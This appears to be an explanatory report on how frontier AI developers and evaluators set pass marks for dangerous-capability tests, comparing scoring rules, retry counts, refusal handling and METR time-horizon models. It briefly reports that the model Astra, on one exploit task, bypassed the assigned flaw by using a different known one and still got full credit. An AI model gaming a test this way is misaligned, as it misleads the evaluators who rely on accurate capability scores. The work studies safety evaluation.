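Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, just over the pass mark, but met all the DNA criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic still treated it as a CB-1 model, so the marks didn't determine the decision. The company had already treated less capable models that way, and found it difficult to say with confidence whether this one had crossed the threshold.

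The ExploitBench rows show how much the scoring rule can change the reported result. Suppose an agent gains complete control of the program in one run out of five, earning all 16 of the benchmark's points, and earns nothing in the other four. OpenAI's rule gives it 100%. One of Anthropic's measures pools three runs chosen at random from the five, which would give 60% on average. Another, the mean per run, gives 3.2 points out of 16, or 20%. All three scores are correct. Astra's 100% and Mythos 5.1's average of 11.8 points per run can't be compared directly because they come from different scoring rules.

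Earlier frameworks tied thresholds more closely to consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the company had put the stronger safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

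Google DeepMind's 2025 approach comes closest to a numerical pass mark, since it maps each capability threshold to a measurable score. Shah and colleagues also propose giving testers extra advantages when they probe a model's protections, such as full knowledge of the defences or deliberately weakened ones, to allow for attackers who try harder than evaluators. A low pass mark in a capability test also allows for such attackers, but it is cruder because it doesn't show which advantage an attacker would need.

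Vague thresholds are common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

### How the required rate changes a time horizon

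METR's time horizons show how much the choice of rate matters even when the runs are the same. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give the formula:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

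Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in that study. Both horizons doubled about every 205 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. But at that pace, a threshold set at a fixed task length would trigger 14 to 18 months later if it required 80% success instead of 50%.

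The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

- chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

The constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one. The measured gap is larger for GPT-5, whose horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdko quoted in a 2025 forum post. The table compares METR's curve, fitted to those two figures, with the constant-failure-rate model.

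| Required success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

The same agent could thus have a horizon of half a minute or more than a day. The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But an attacker who can retry freely cares about something like the top row.

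The constant-failure-rate model probably misses the gap because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. It can therefore do about two thirds of these tasks if one success is enough, but only about one third if every run has to succeed. Retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes solves, so a 10% horizon overstates what retrying would achieve on any particular task.

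METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For the newest models, a pass mark at a low success rate may therefore be beyond what these tasks can measure.

### The case for counting any success, and against

The main argument for a cautious rule is that failing to protect a dangerous model would do much more harm than protecting a harmless one. If it would do 20 times as much harm, protection is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. On those figures, "we cannot rule it out" is a sensible trigger, and waiting for a reliable success rate would be reckless. OpenAI adds that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, since better prompting, longer runs or further training could draw out more than its testers saw.

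OpenAI also scores its own defences this way. In its tests with persistent attackers, a model counts as robust only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Given that standard for safeguards, it would be odd to judge the underlying capability by its average result.

A score that counts any success rises with the number of attempts and soon stops distinguishing between models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. Under this scoring rule, such a run gets full credit unless someone checks how the model succeeded.

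However, allowing more attempts doesn't always raise scores much. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have brought it to 96%. Most of its failures were on tasks it could not do at all, so allowing four attempts exaggerated its ability less than one might fear.

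Counting refusals as successes is harder to defend. Astra correctly answered 63% of the 60 questions on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% pass mark, but counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its adjusted scores mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. A model that refused every question would score 100%. The adjusted score is a valid upper bound, but making a model safer can raise its measured danger. Leaving out refused questions, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests, gives about 86%, which is still above the pass mark but assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others. The best solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI does for its most serious biological threshold.

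False alarms also cause problems. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin. If every model crosses the line on a single lucky run, the line also fails to distinguish the models that need the most protection. A cautious rule works better as a trigger for closer investigation than as a measurement. One success is enough reason to read the transcript, repeat the run and estimate p. The final mark should depend on p, d and the cost of an attempt.

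### Reporting attempts and budgets

These formulas don't work on a result that gives only the share of tasks passed. Irregular's summary of Astra's long scenarios is more useful because it reports both that the model succeeded at least once on nine scenarios out of ten and that its average success rate was 59%. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the limits were too tight.

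The law relies largely on what developers choose to write down. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. It is hard to show that a developer has broken a framework that sets no success rate, number of attempts or budget.

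A useful entry for the practice server might read: 3 passes in 30 independent runs, at most 10 million tokens each, one submission per run, $2 per run on average, no refusals, no defenders, all three passes through the intended flaw. This works out to $20 per success. If one failure in ten would end a real campaign, the attacker has about a 53% chance of getting in before that happens. The 95% interval for p runs from 2% to 27%, so that chance could be as low as 18% or as high as 78%.
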